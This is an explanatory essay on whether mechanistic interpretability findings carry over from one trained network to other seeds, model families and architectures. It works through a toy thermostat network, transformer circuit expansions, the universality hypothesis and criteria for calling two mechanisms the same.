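# Extending interpretability from single trained networks to model families and architectures

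## Background: trained networks, model families and interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch relevant here, tries to identify which parts of a network carry out a behaviour and what computations they perform. Most of this work explains one trained network at a time, but the people who want to use an explanation usually want it to cover a wider class, such as every network that the same training procedure could have produced, a series of models in several sizes, or any network of a given design. An explanation that is correct for one network may not hold for the rest of the class.

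### From a design to a trained network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. At each step it multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The architecture is the structure of this chain before the weights have any values. A very small architecture takes one number x, feeds it to two hidden units and combines what they return:

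f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c

ReLU, a common nonlinear function, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The architecture leaves seven numbers for training to set. Suppose x is how many degrees a room is above its target temperature, and the network should output a penalty of 3 for every degree too warm and 1 for every degree too cold. Training starts with random values for the seven numbers, runs examples through the network and adjusts the numbers a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The training recipe consists of the architecture, the data, the method for drawing the starting values, the loss and the optimiser (the rule for making the adjustments).

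A recipe leaves some things to chance, mainly the starting values and the order of the data. The seed, a number given to the random number generator, fixes both. A recipe and a seed together produce an instance, which is one trained network with a particular set of weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines an instance similarly, by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset. A model family is a set of instances that share a design and differ in stated ways. The Pythia language models, which Trott uses, come in several sizes, and for four of those sizes, models trained with nine further seeds are public.

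Changing the random seed often has little effect on a network's performance. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the same architecture but different random initialisations. Their accuracy on the validation images ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. Despite these similar scores, a given weight in one network need not resemble the weight in the same position in another.

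### What an explanation refers to

In one example, which we call instance A, training the thermostat network ends at w = (1, −1), b = (0, 0), v = (3, 1) and c = 0. Its first hidden unit returns a positive number only when the room is too warm, and its second only when the room is too cold. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "too warm" here. As an example from a real network, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit tuned to a different orientation.

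A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out some computation. In the same classifier, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars by combining earlier features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

To check that a component does what an explanation claims, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove or replace its output and see what changes. If we set the first unit of instance A to zero, the penalty for a room two degrees too warm drops from 6 to 0, but the penalty for a room two degrees too cold stays at 2, so the first unit handles warm rooms.

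However, single units are often a poor guide. InceptionV1 also contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the layer after the car detector spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this spreading superposition. It is one reason they define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to recover such directions. It rewrites the units' activations, the numbers they return for a given input, as a combination of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Blackwell's *Understanding Circuits in Large Language Models* gives "mentions of code" and "legal terminology" as examples of what an entry can stand for. Each SAE has its own training run and seed, so two SAEs may differ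 even when they are trained on the same network.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds its output back in. If a token's stream starts as (1, 0, 2), one layer adds (0, 3, 0) and the next adds (−1, 0, 1), the stream then holds (0, 3, 3). An attention head copies information from one token's stream to another's. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and their outputs add up.

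Heads can also work together across layers. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. In an induction circuit, a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, then finds the position after the first "Marie" and raises the probability of "Curie". Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

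The attention head may not be the natural unit of explanation, though it is convenient to treat it as one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), that heads, like neurons, can respond to several unrelated things. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* goes further, using transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, where the correct calculation for each factor is known in advance. The heads need not divide the work by factor, because the task constrains only the sum of their contributions.

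### Why "head 3 in layer 4" does not carry over

Swapping instance A's two hidden units, along with the weights going into and out of each, gives instance B, with w = (−1, 1) and v = (1, 3). B adds the same two terms in the other order, so its output is identical to A's for every x. The outgoing weights have to move too, because swapping only the incoming weights would change the penalty for a room two degrees too warm from 6 to 2. Reordering hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry.

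Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the general version. Let a permutation matrix P reorder the units of a layer with incoming weights W₁, biases b₁ and outgoing weights W₂. The new weights are

W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

The nonlinear function σ acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). The factor Pᵀ in the next layer then undoes the reordering, because PᵀP is the identity. A layer of h units has h! orderings, a number that grows very quickly with h. For a plain network with three layers of 512 units, Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent weight settings, compared with an upper estimate of 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Only the random seed determines which of the equivalent settings a training run ends in.

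Seeds can also differ in ways that are not reorderings. Consider a third setting of the thermostat network, instance C, with w = (1, 1), b = (0, 10), v = (4, −1) and c = 10. For any room no more than ten degrees too cold, it gives exactly the same penalties as A and B. The table shows the penalties for a room two degrees too warm, then for a room two degrees too cold.

| Instance | Intact | First unit ablated | Second unit ablated |
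|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2 | 0, 2 | 6, 0 |
| B | 6, 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 2 |
| C | 6, 2 | −2, 2 | 18, 10 |

"The first unit handles warm rooms" is true of A and false of B, although the two differ only in bookkeeping. We can repair the claim by matching units according to what they do. Matching doesn't help with C, because C has no unit for cold rooms. Its second unit is active throughout the normal range, and its first corrects the total once the room is too warm. C also behaves differently when the temperature is extreme enough. For a room fifteen degrees too cold, A and B give 15 and C gives 10.

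The same problem affects transformers. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write an attention layer as a sum over its heads, so reordering the heads only reorders the terms and leaves the output unchanged. Each head's coordinates must stay together, however. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) considers a layer with two heads of four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates, 39,168 mix coordinates between the heads, which generally changes the layer's function. In a numerical check, exchanging a single coordinate between the heads changed the layer's output.

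So the "3" in "head 3 in layer 4" is a storage slot, and knowing it for one instance doesn't help you choose which head to examine in another. The "4" is a little more informative, because layers run in a fixed order and a head in layer 4 can use whatever the first three layers have written to the stream. But the architecture doesn't force a particular function to form in layer 4 rather than layer 5.

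Directions have a similar and arguably worse problem. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate it, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves as before. A direction that stands for "legal terminology" in one instance may therefore have no particular meaning in another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that transformers of one architecture compute the same function up to such a rotation. If that were right, one could learn the rotation and use it to transfer features between instances. The evidence comes from small models, the largest being Pythia-70m, and even there the match holds for activations and not for the weights that produce them. Instance C shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee such a match.

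### The universality hypothesis

Li and colleagues studied how alike independently trained networks are after allowing for this relabelling. They used the term "convergent learning" for the possibility that the networks' representations are largely the same, and found a shared core of features alongside others that only some networks learned. Olah and colleagues made the explicit claim now known as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." As evidence, they pointed to curve detectors, and to units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, in four image architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50).

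They acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. They also explained that correlated units would not settle the question, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs even though they are importantly different features. They wanted to see several features carefully characterised in many models, and then to see it shown that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each model.

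The hypothesis comes in two strengths, which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, separate. According to strong universality, any two models with similar training end up with the same features and the same circuits. According to weak universality, models share only certain general principles, and the features and circuits that put those principles into practice vary somewhat arbitrarily from one model to the next. (Their own experiments, on small networks that learn algebraic operations, favoured the weak form.)

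Strong universality has to mean "the same up to relabelling", since otherwise instances A and B would already refute it. Instance C is a counterexample even in this sense, at least as a possible outcome of training. All three instances fit a weak claim, that a ReLU switching on at the target temperature produces the change of slope there. But this architecture has no other way to produce a change of slope, so we learn little from the claim about what training does. A weak claim is more informative the more conceivable networks it rules out.

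### The open problem, and what depends on it

Sharkey and colleagues list extending interpretability to other model families and architectures among the field's open problems. They write that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability work has been on just three model families: convolutional image models, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. They ask whether interpretability methods apply to architectures other than the ones they were developed for and, relatedly, whether conclusions carry over from one model family to another.

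Whether a method transfers between models is a separate question from whether a finding does. Ablation works on all three thermostat networks but gives a different finding for each. A finding can also hold in a model where the method used to reach it doesn't work. State space models process text through a running internal state and need not contain any attention heads, and without them a method that reads attention patterns can't be applied. Such a model might still complete "Marie" with "Curie" by an equivalent of the induction circuit. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies in which certain methods did transfer to some state space models, which is encouraging about the methods but doesn't establish that the mechanisms are the same. They also note that researchers who study only transformers cannot distinguish facts about transformers from facts about language models in general.

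Much research strategy depends on the answer to the second question. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers, and without the feed-forward blocks that normally sit between attention layers, in the hope of finding patterns that also apply to models like GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Chughtai and colleagues write that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will transfer to the models people use. If it fails, they add, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models, but effort should shift towards automated methods that can work directly on the models of interest. Academic work on small open models also depends on findings transferring when its conclusions are meant to inform the safety of much larger closed models.

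The issue has practical consequences for audits. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that an auditor who can probe a network's internals has a better chance of finding rare but serious errors than one who only tests its behaviour. An auditor might find a worrying circuit and record it as a list of heads and directions. If the developer then retrains from scratch with a new seed, the list no longer refers to anything. Further training from the audited weights is a milder change, but *Polymorphism Is Rotation* extends its hypothesis to checkpoints of a single run. If this is right, the recorded directions can drift there too. Behavioural tests may not reveal a change of mechanism. For example, an auditor who tried only rooms within ten degrees of the target would pass both A and C.

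The work needed to interpret each new model also depends on how far universality holds. If it holds strongly, Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features", and studying a new model would consist largely of locating known entries. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they expect researchers to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. They also allow for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned from scratch. An interpretability team would then have to compare several trained networks to find out which of its earlier findings it can reuse after only a quick check.

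## What an explanation of an architecture claims

The statement "Transformers use induction heads to repeat names" could be about every possible transformer, most transformers that one training recipe produces, or the single model that a researcher examined. Evidence about the single model doesn't establish either of the broader claims. Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for drawing a representative sample of language models, which makes it hard to specify which population a study is about.

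### Three claims and their quantifiers

Trott writes an instance as m(A, θ, D), where A is the architecture, θ the parameters before training and D the dataset. (This A is unrelated to thermostat instance A.) Trott's notation leaves out the loss, the optimiser and the order of the data, so we assume for now that these stay fixed. We write f(A, w) for the network with architecture A and any weights w, including weights that no training run would reach.

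Let P be some property of a network, such as containing an induction head. The three claims differ in their quantifier.

| Claim | Formal statement | Thermostat example |
|---|---|---|
| All-weights claim | For every w, P holds of f(A, w) | The graph of the penalty consists of straight lines with at most two bends |
| Recipe claim | With D fixed and θ drawn at random by the initialisation scheme, P holds of m(A, θ, D) with probability at least q | At least 90 per cent of seeds put a bend within half a degree of the target |
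| Instance claim | P holds of m(A, θ₀, D₀) for one particular θ₀ and D₀ | In instance A, the first unit handles warm rooms |

The thermostat's all-weights claim follows from its formula. A ReLU unit changes the slope at one temperature at most, and the network has two such units, so no weights can produce a third bend. The 90 per cent in the recipe claim is invented, and testing it would require training networks from many seeds and counting how many fit the claim. One ablation on one network is enough to test the instance claim.

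An all-weights claim entails the corresponding recipe claim for every recipe that uses the architecture, but those recipe claims don't entail the all-weights claim. A single instance with property P shows that its recipe can produce such a network, and a single instance can also refute an all-weights claim. Instance C, for example, refutes the claim that every weight setting with the right penalties in the normal range has a unit for cold rooms, but it would not refute the claim that most seeds produce such a unit.

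Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives an example of how the claims get confused. A hypothetical researcher finds two attention heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14m that track which adjectives belong to which noun, and reports them by number. A reviewer asks what the finding establishes about the same model retrained from another seed. The head numbers certainly don't carry over. The claim that networks trained this way contain noun phrase heads might carry over, but it is a claim about the training recipe, and the researcher has examined only one such network.

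### A claim that holds for every setting of the weights

Elhage and colleagues derived a claim about a small transformer with a single attention layer that holds for any setting of its weights. They left out the feed-forward blocks. They also left out biases and layer normalisation, which they consider a more superficial change. The derivation below also ignores token positions.

Write the token at position i as tᵢ, a list with a one at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into the initial contents of the residual stream, xᵢ = W_E tᵢ. Each head h then does two things. It computes a score for every pair of positions,

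sʰᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ Wʰ_QK xⱼ

and a softmax turns the scores for the current position i into attention weights αʰᵢⱼ. (A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to one.) The head then copies information from position j to position i in proportion to these weights, using a second matrix Wʰ_OV that determines what it reads and how it writes the result. Finally, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Altogether, the logits at position i are

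zᵢ = W_U ( xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ≤ᵢ αʰᵢⱼ Wʰ_OV xⱼ )

Substituting xᵢ = W_E tᵢ and multiplying out the bracket gives

zᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ≤ᵢ αʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ

This is a sum over paths from input tokens to output scores. The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer, and each head adds another path. The derivation does not depend on training, so it holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

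W_U W_E has an entry for every pair of tokens. Multiplying it by tᵢ selects the entries for the current token, so the direct path can adjust the next token's probability based only on the current token, as a bigram model does. Elhage and colleagues note that in larger networks the direct-path term often helps with pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

A head's path involves three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token and the candidate for the next one. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", "keep" is the source, "in" is the current token and "mind" is the candidate. Each head has two tables. The first, W_Eᵀ Wʰ_QK W_E, gives the score for attending from "in" to "keep", and the second, W_U Wʰ_OV W_E, gives the effect of "keep" on "mind".

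Suppose the text so far is "keep in", and the exponentiated attention scores are 4 for "keep" and 1 for "in". The head puts 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of its attention on "keep". If the second table has 5 for the pair ("keep", "mind") and 0 for the pair ("in", "mind"), the head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the logit for "mind". The direct path adds 1, so the total is 5.

If a third token is added earlier in the text, with an exponentiated score of 95 and no effect on "mind", attention on "keep" falls to 4/100 and the total to 1.2, although neither table has changed. The network is therefore a sum of bigram and skip-trigram terms for every weight setting only if the size of a skip-trigram term may depend on the rest of the text. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a footnote. A fixed list of skip-trigrams whose effects add up would be a weaker kind of model. For instance, it could not compute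 whether exactly one of two earlier tokens is present, which two competing heads can do.

The expansion also shows a limit on what a single head can do. A head's effect on a candidate is an attention weight, which is always positive, multiplied by a number that depends only on the source and the candidate. So if one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The direct path or another head can compensate, but no choice of weights prevents the head itself from making these errors. Elhage and colleagues report often seeing such errors in trained networks.

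The same reasoning explains why induction heads need two layers. In a one-layer network, the stream at each earlier position contains only that position's own token when the head computes its scores, so an induction head has no record of the preceding token to match. The closest behavior that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models depends on a quirk of tokenization. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, while "Ralph" without one becomes "R" and "alph", so a head at "R" can attend back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

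### What the expansion leaves open

A second layer makes induction heads possible but doesn't guarantee them. If we set every Wʰ_OV to zero, the architecture stays the same but none of the heads affects the output. This counterexample applies to any learned circuit that works through attention heads, so "every transformer contains this circuit" is false as a claim about all possible weights. Claims about all weights are better suited to describing the form of the computation and proving that certain mechanisms are impossible.

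In the one-layer case, the expansion shows which tables to look at but not what training puts in them. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying, meaning that attending to a token raises the probability of that same token. They measured this through the eigenvalues of each head's second table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, and a random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one trained model were significantly copying, whereas tables made from randomly initialised weights looked like random matrices. The architecture was the same before and after, so copying is a product of training. (They treat the measure as strong but not conclusive evidence, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower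 the scores of some tokens it attends to.)

Other entries depend on the data in more particular ways. The skip-trigram "Israel … K" followed by "nes" makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Some also depend on the rest of the network. A head may have a weight of zero for a useful skip-trigram because another head already supplies it, and training with a different seed could distribute the skip-trigrams differently among the heads.

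With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the network to understanding a giant linear regression, or a large database that one knows how to query. They see no remaining mystery about the algorithm, but nobody could hold the tables' contents in their head.

Deeper networks are harder to explain. Two layers of 12 heads each give 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer. Attention in the second layer also depends on the first layer's output, so its scores no longer come from a simple table of token pairs. Feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to the stream, which is a sum over paths, so their output doesn't split into a separate term for each path. The part of an explanation that holds for all weights is therefore less complete for the language models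 people use than it is here.

### Understanding the recipe or the trained network

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue, mainly to draw a lesson for neuroscience, that the code that defines a network and how it learns may be a better thing to understand than the contents of the trained network. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students who study such code come to really understand it. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in comparable terms how it tells a cat from a dog.

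Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on compressibility. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Any short list leaves out many rules that would still improve play, and books that try to teach Go this way have largely failed to capture it. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to be at least as hard to summarise, because most of what they know comes from a world full of arbitrary facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no principle would let us derive these facts. The architecture, the objective and the learning rule, by contrast, can be written in a few equations. They are also more useful to someone who wants to build something new, since trained weights help mainly with the task the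 network already performs.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may still find a compact description of trained networks. To pass their demanding test, it would have to let engineers write a powerful network directly, without training it.

The one-layer transformer gives them some support, since understanding its algorithm still left billions of table entries. But their argument is about describing a whole network well enough to reproduce its performance, and interpretability researchers often want to explain less than that. The induction circuit takes a couple of sentences to describe, and the description is useful even if the network also contains a million unrelated facts. Understanding a recipe also isn't enough to know which mechanism it will produce. Someone who knows the thermostat's formula, loss and optimiser can't tell whether a run will end at instance A or somewhere like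 instance C without running it or having a theory of training that predicts the outcome.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, locate the thing to be explained inside the trained network. As a network learns to generalise to new data, they argue, internal structure forms in it, and this structure is why it gives the answers it does. A good explanation should expose that structure. They distinguish two standards:

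- An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network.
- It is explanatorily faithful, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

One explanation of the thermostat networks is that one unit measures how far the room is above the target, the other measures how far below, and the network adds 3 times the first to the second. Within the normal range, this explanation is behaviourally faithful to both instance A and instance C, but explanatorily faithful only to A. For a room two degrees too warm, both networks output 6, as the explanation predicts. It also predicts hidden activations of 2 and 0, which is correct for A, but C has activations of 2 and 12.

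The two positions agree on more than first appears. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, and they also deny that a full list of a network's calculations is a good explanation, even though such a list amounts to a proof of the output. The main disagreement is over how much of a trained network's behaviour comes from regularities short enough for people to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal structure didn't correspond at least roughly to structure in the world, though they accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics. They also name, but don't argue for, a conjecture that interpretability needs, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. The balloons are a reason to expect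 that a sizeable share of behaviour doesn't come from short regularities, though perhaps not in the parts of a network that a safety researcher most wants to explain.

Even if the argument from miracles works, it only gives a reason to expect some structure in each successful network, and A and C both succeed in the normal range. Explanatory faithfulness relates one explanation to one model on one distribution of inputs. Explaining a family in this sense requires showing that the same explanation is faithful to many of its members, and the recipe determines which networks are members. So a researcher who agrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi about what to explain still needs the recipe that Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying.

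### Can a claim be about architecture alone?

A claim that holds for all weights can be about architecture alone. Claims about what networks learn are harder to make about architecture alone, because the same architecture can learn very differently from different starting weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two influences in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. An inductive bias is anything other than the data that affects which solution a network finds.

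The four architectures compared were the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the convolutional network (CNN), the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the transformer. An MLP connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. A CNN applies the same small filters across an image. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal memory.

For each architecture, they searched for good starting weights by meta-learning, which is training on many related tasks so that the network can then learn a new one quickly. If θ are the starting weights, the network sees a few examples of a new task and takes one step,

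θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss on those examples, α is a list of step sizes, one for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (This α is unrelated to the attention weights.) An outer training loop then adjusts θ and α so that θ′ does well on further examples of the same task. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models in this way and compared them with the same architectures trained as usual from random weights.

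On the easiest of the three tasks, the differences between architectures almost vanished when the networks started from learned initial weights. The networks had to work out a rule, such as "not red and large", from pictures of objects with four features. With ten examples and random initial weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 77.5 per cent for the MLP to 84.2 per cent for the CNN. After one step from learned initial weights, all four architectures were between 93.5 and 94.6 per cent.

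A harder task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The networks received five examples of each of 20 characters and then classified new drawings of them, so guessing would give 5 per cent accuracy. The table shows percentage accuracy on alphabets not used in meta-training.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Start learned from all 30 training alphabets | Start learned from ancient alphabets only |
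|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| CNN | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

The transformer went from well behind the CNN to almost level with it. The LSTM improved but stayed far behind, and the gap between the best and worst architectures grew slightly, from 65 to 69 points. Architecture also mattered more when the starting weights came from a narrower set of tasks. When meta-trained on ancient alphabets alone, the CNN lost 5 points and the transformer lost 34. The smaller number of alphabets can't be the reason, since seven Middle Eastern or five European alphabets gave nearly the same results as all 30.

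The third task was arithmetic with remainders, where the networks had to infer a function from noisy samples. When Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on divisors up to 20 and tested on divisors from 21 to 40, every architecture failed, with mean squared error below 0.3 on familiar divisors and above 50 on the new ones.

Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except where a network has to generalise well beyond the tasks it has practised on. Their experiment doesn't completely isolate the initial weights, because the step sizes were learned too. Learned initial weights also carry information from the tasks that produced them, so some of what Trott's notation puts under θ comes from data. The same is true whenever someone fine-tunes a pretrained model. The experiment also measured only performance, so two architectures with the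 same accuracy may have reached it by different mechanisms.

Still, the result is a serious problem for loosely worded claims about architectures. "Transformers are bad at learning new characters from five examples" is true of the transformer that scored 12 per cent but not of the one that scored 90. The claim should have been limited to transformers with conventional random starting weights. To credit a learned mechanism to the architecture itself, a researcher would need to vary the rest of the recipe, including the initialisation scheme, the data and the optimiser, and show that the mechanism keeps appearing. Even then, the claim would cover only the range of recipes tried, and the researcher should state that range.

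### Whether general claims are worth making

Given how much work this is, one might doubt that it is necessary. Trott answers two objections along these lines.

One objection is that interpretability only needs to describe individual models. Psychologists call such research idiographic, while nomothetic research looks for general laws. Trott concedes that generalisation isn't a concern if interpretability is idiographic, but replies that the field does seem to aim at universal findings and that these would make its work far more tractable. This reply describes what researchers want but doesn't show that they are right to want it. For an auditor who has to approve one model with fixed weights, an accurate claim about that model may be all that matters. The objection is weaker where people apply findings to models other than the one studied. For example, drawing conclusions about a large model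 from experiments on a small one relies on a general claim, even if nobody has stated it.

The other objection is that if automated tools can quickly find the circuits in any new network, researchers won't need general claims to predict them. Trott replies that a theory of which models share mechanisms, and why, would itself be a sign of scientific progress. Trott adds that automated tools would produce huge numbers of circuit descriptions, and researchers would need a common vocabulary to compare them.

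These replies are reasonable, but they mostly concern science, and the objection is practical. It has practical answers too. A tool can analyse only networks that exist, so a developer can't use it to predict which mechanisms a recipe is likely to produce before paying for the training run. The tool also needs validation. Researchers typically check a method on networks whose circuits they know and then apply it to networks whose circuits they don't, which assumes that the new networks resemble the old ones in the relevant ways. However, automation would make general claims much easier to test, because most of the work is in examining enough networks.

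### A template for a family-level claim

Trott suggests wordings for findings that cover several models, such as "attention heads performing function X were identified across model instances", followed by a list of the instances. This is a good way to report a sample, but it makes no commitment about any network outside the list. A claim about a family needs to make one:

*In at least a fraction q of the networks in population N, mechanism M is present according to criterion S. Result R would refute this.*

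The table fills in the template for the imaginary noun phrase heads. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Part | Noun phrase heads in Pythia-14m |
|---|---|
| Population (N) | All networks that the Pythia-14m recipe produces from a random seed, at the end of training |
| Mechanism (M) | One or two attention heads that carry information from adjectives to the noun they describe |
| Criterion of sameness (S) | Ablating the heads lowers accuracy at matching adjectives to nouns by at least ten percentage points, and ablating the same number of other heads in that layer does not |
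| Expected frequency (q) | 80 per cent |
| Refuting result (R) | The heads are present in four or fewer of the nine further public seeds |

The population should include only networks that the evidence supports generalizing to. Here, that includes models trained from new seeds, but not larger Pythia models or models trained on other languages. The mechanism has to be specific enough that a network could do the task without it. If M were "some combination of components that tracks adjectives", any network that could do the task would have it, and the claim would be about behaviour.

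The criterion in the table is functional: it depends on what the heads do. Function is one of five dimensions along which Trott proposes that mechanisms can correspond. Others include their position in the network and when they appear during training. A researcher has to choose which dimensions to use before examining the new networks. Otherwise, they can easily rescue the claim by relaxing the criterion each time a network fails it.

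The expected frequency separates this from an all-weights claim, which a single exception would refute. If the true frequency were 80 per cent, the heads would be found in four or fewer of nine independent seeds only about 2 per cent of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the claim is too strong. But a low count could also mean that the method missed heads that were there, so the researcher should first run the whole procedure on the original network, where the heads are known, and on a copy with those heads removed.

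## When two networks count as using the same mechanism

The criterion for noun phrase heads was an ablation test. A network had the mechanism if removing one or two heads lowered its accuracy enough. Another researcher might also require the heads to sit in layer 4, or to appear at a certain point in training, and might count three of nine networks where the first researcher counts eight. Both counts could be correct, because the researchers mean different things by "the same mechanism".

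### Five axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they classify cells, since biological networks that do the same job can differ in their details. They compare cells by gene expression, function, connections and activity over time. Trott borrows this approach and proposes five axes along which mechanisms in different networks can correspond.

| Axis | What has to match | Induction heads |
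|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Heads that meet the definition appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | When it forms during training | They follow similar trajectories |
| Positional | Which layer it is in, counted absolutely or as a fraction of the model's depth | They tend to sit at similar relative depths |
| Relational | Which other components it works with | Each relies on an earlier head that records the preceding token |
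| Configurational | Which region or shape it occupies in the space of weights or activations | Trott does not apply this axis to them |

A researcher can test whether a head does an induction head's job by giving the model a string of random tokens repeated twice, because knowledge of grammar or the world doesn't help predict the repetition. The number of tokens seen in training is the natural measure of time for comparing how mechanisms develop. Trott cites research in which several specialised circuits started to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens. When models differ in size, researchers usually have to compare positions by relative depth, because layer 3 is halfway up a six-layer model but only an eighth of the way up a 24-layer one.

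Trott notes that induction heads satisfy the relational axis by definition. This makes the match less impressive than it looks. If a researcher calls a head an induction head only after finding its partner in an earlier layer, every induction head will have a partner.

The configurational axis is the hardest to apply, because two heads that do exactly the same thing can have weights that look unrelated. A fair comparison requires a quantity that doesn't depend on how each network labels its units and directions. One candidate is the table that gives a head's effect on each possible next token, W_U Wʰ_OV W_E, since a rotation of the residual stream cancels out of it. An induction head has to copy, so this table should have mostly positive eigenvalues in every instance. That would be a real correspondence, but it wouldn't distinguish induction heads from other heads, because most heads in Elhage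 and colleagues' one-layer model also copied without being induction heads.

According to Trott, function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as implementing the same function. An induction head in layer 5 is still an induction head if its counterpart sits in layer 4 or formed earlier in training. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and disagreement can be informative. For example, Trott found that the timing of when heads attending to the preceding token formed was more regular than their location.

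Trott's claim that a shared function is necessary for a shared mechanism is narrow and nearly true by definition. It doesn't imply that a shared function is sufficient. Trott draws a comparison with evolutionary biology, where different systems often do the same job in different ways.

In thermostat networks A and C, ablating the first unit changes the penalty for warm rooms and leaves the penalty for cold rooms unchanged, so the two units match in function by this test. But the circuits around them differ on the relational axis. In A, the unit works beside a separate unit for cold rooms, while in C it corrects a unit that is active throughout the normal range.

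### Comparing implementations

Using any of these axes requires first knowing which mechanism to look for. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a criterion meant to avoid this requirement. They define an interpretation as an algorithm that people can understand and that describes how a network does a task, and an implementation as any network the algorithm correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

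One interpretation of the thermostat is the earlier explanation, which adds separate penalties for warm and cold rooms. Instances A and B implement it. Another interpretation starts with a total that falls as the room gets warmer, then corrects it once the room is too warm. Instance C implements this one but A does not, so the two interpretations are not equivalent, even though their penalties match.

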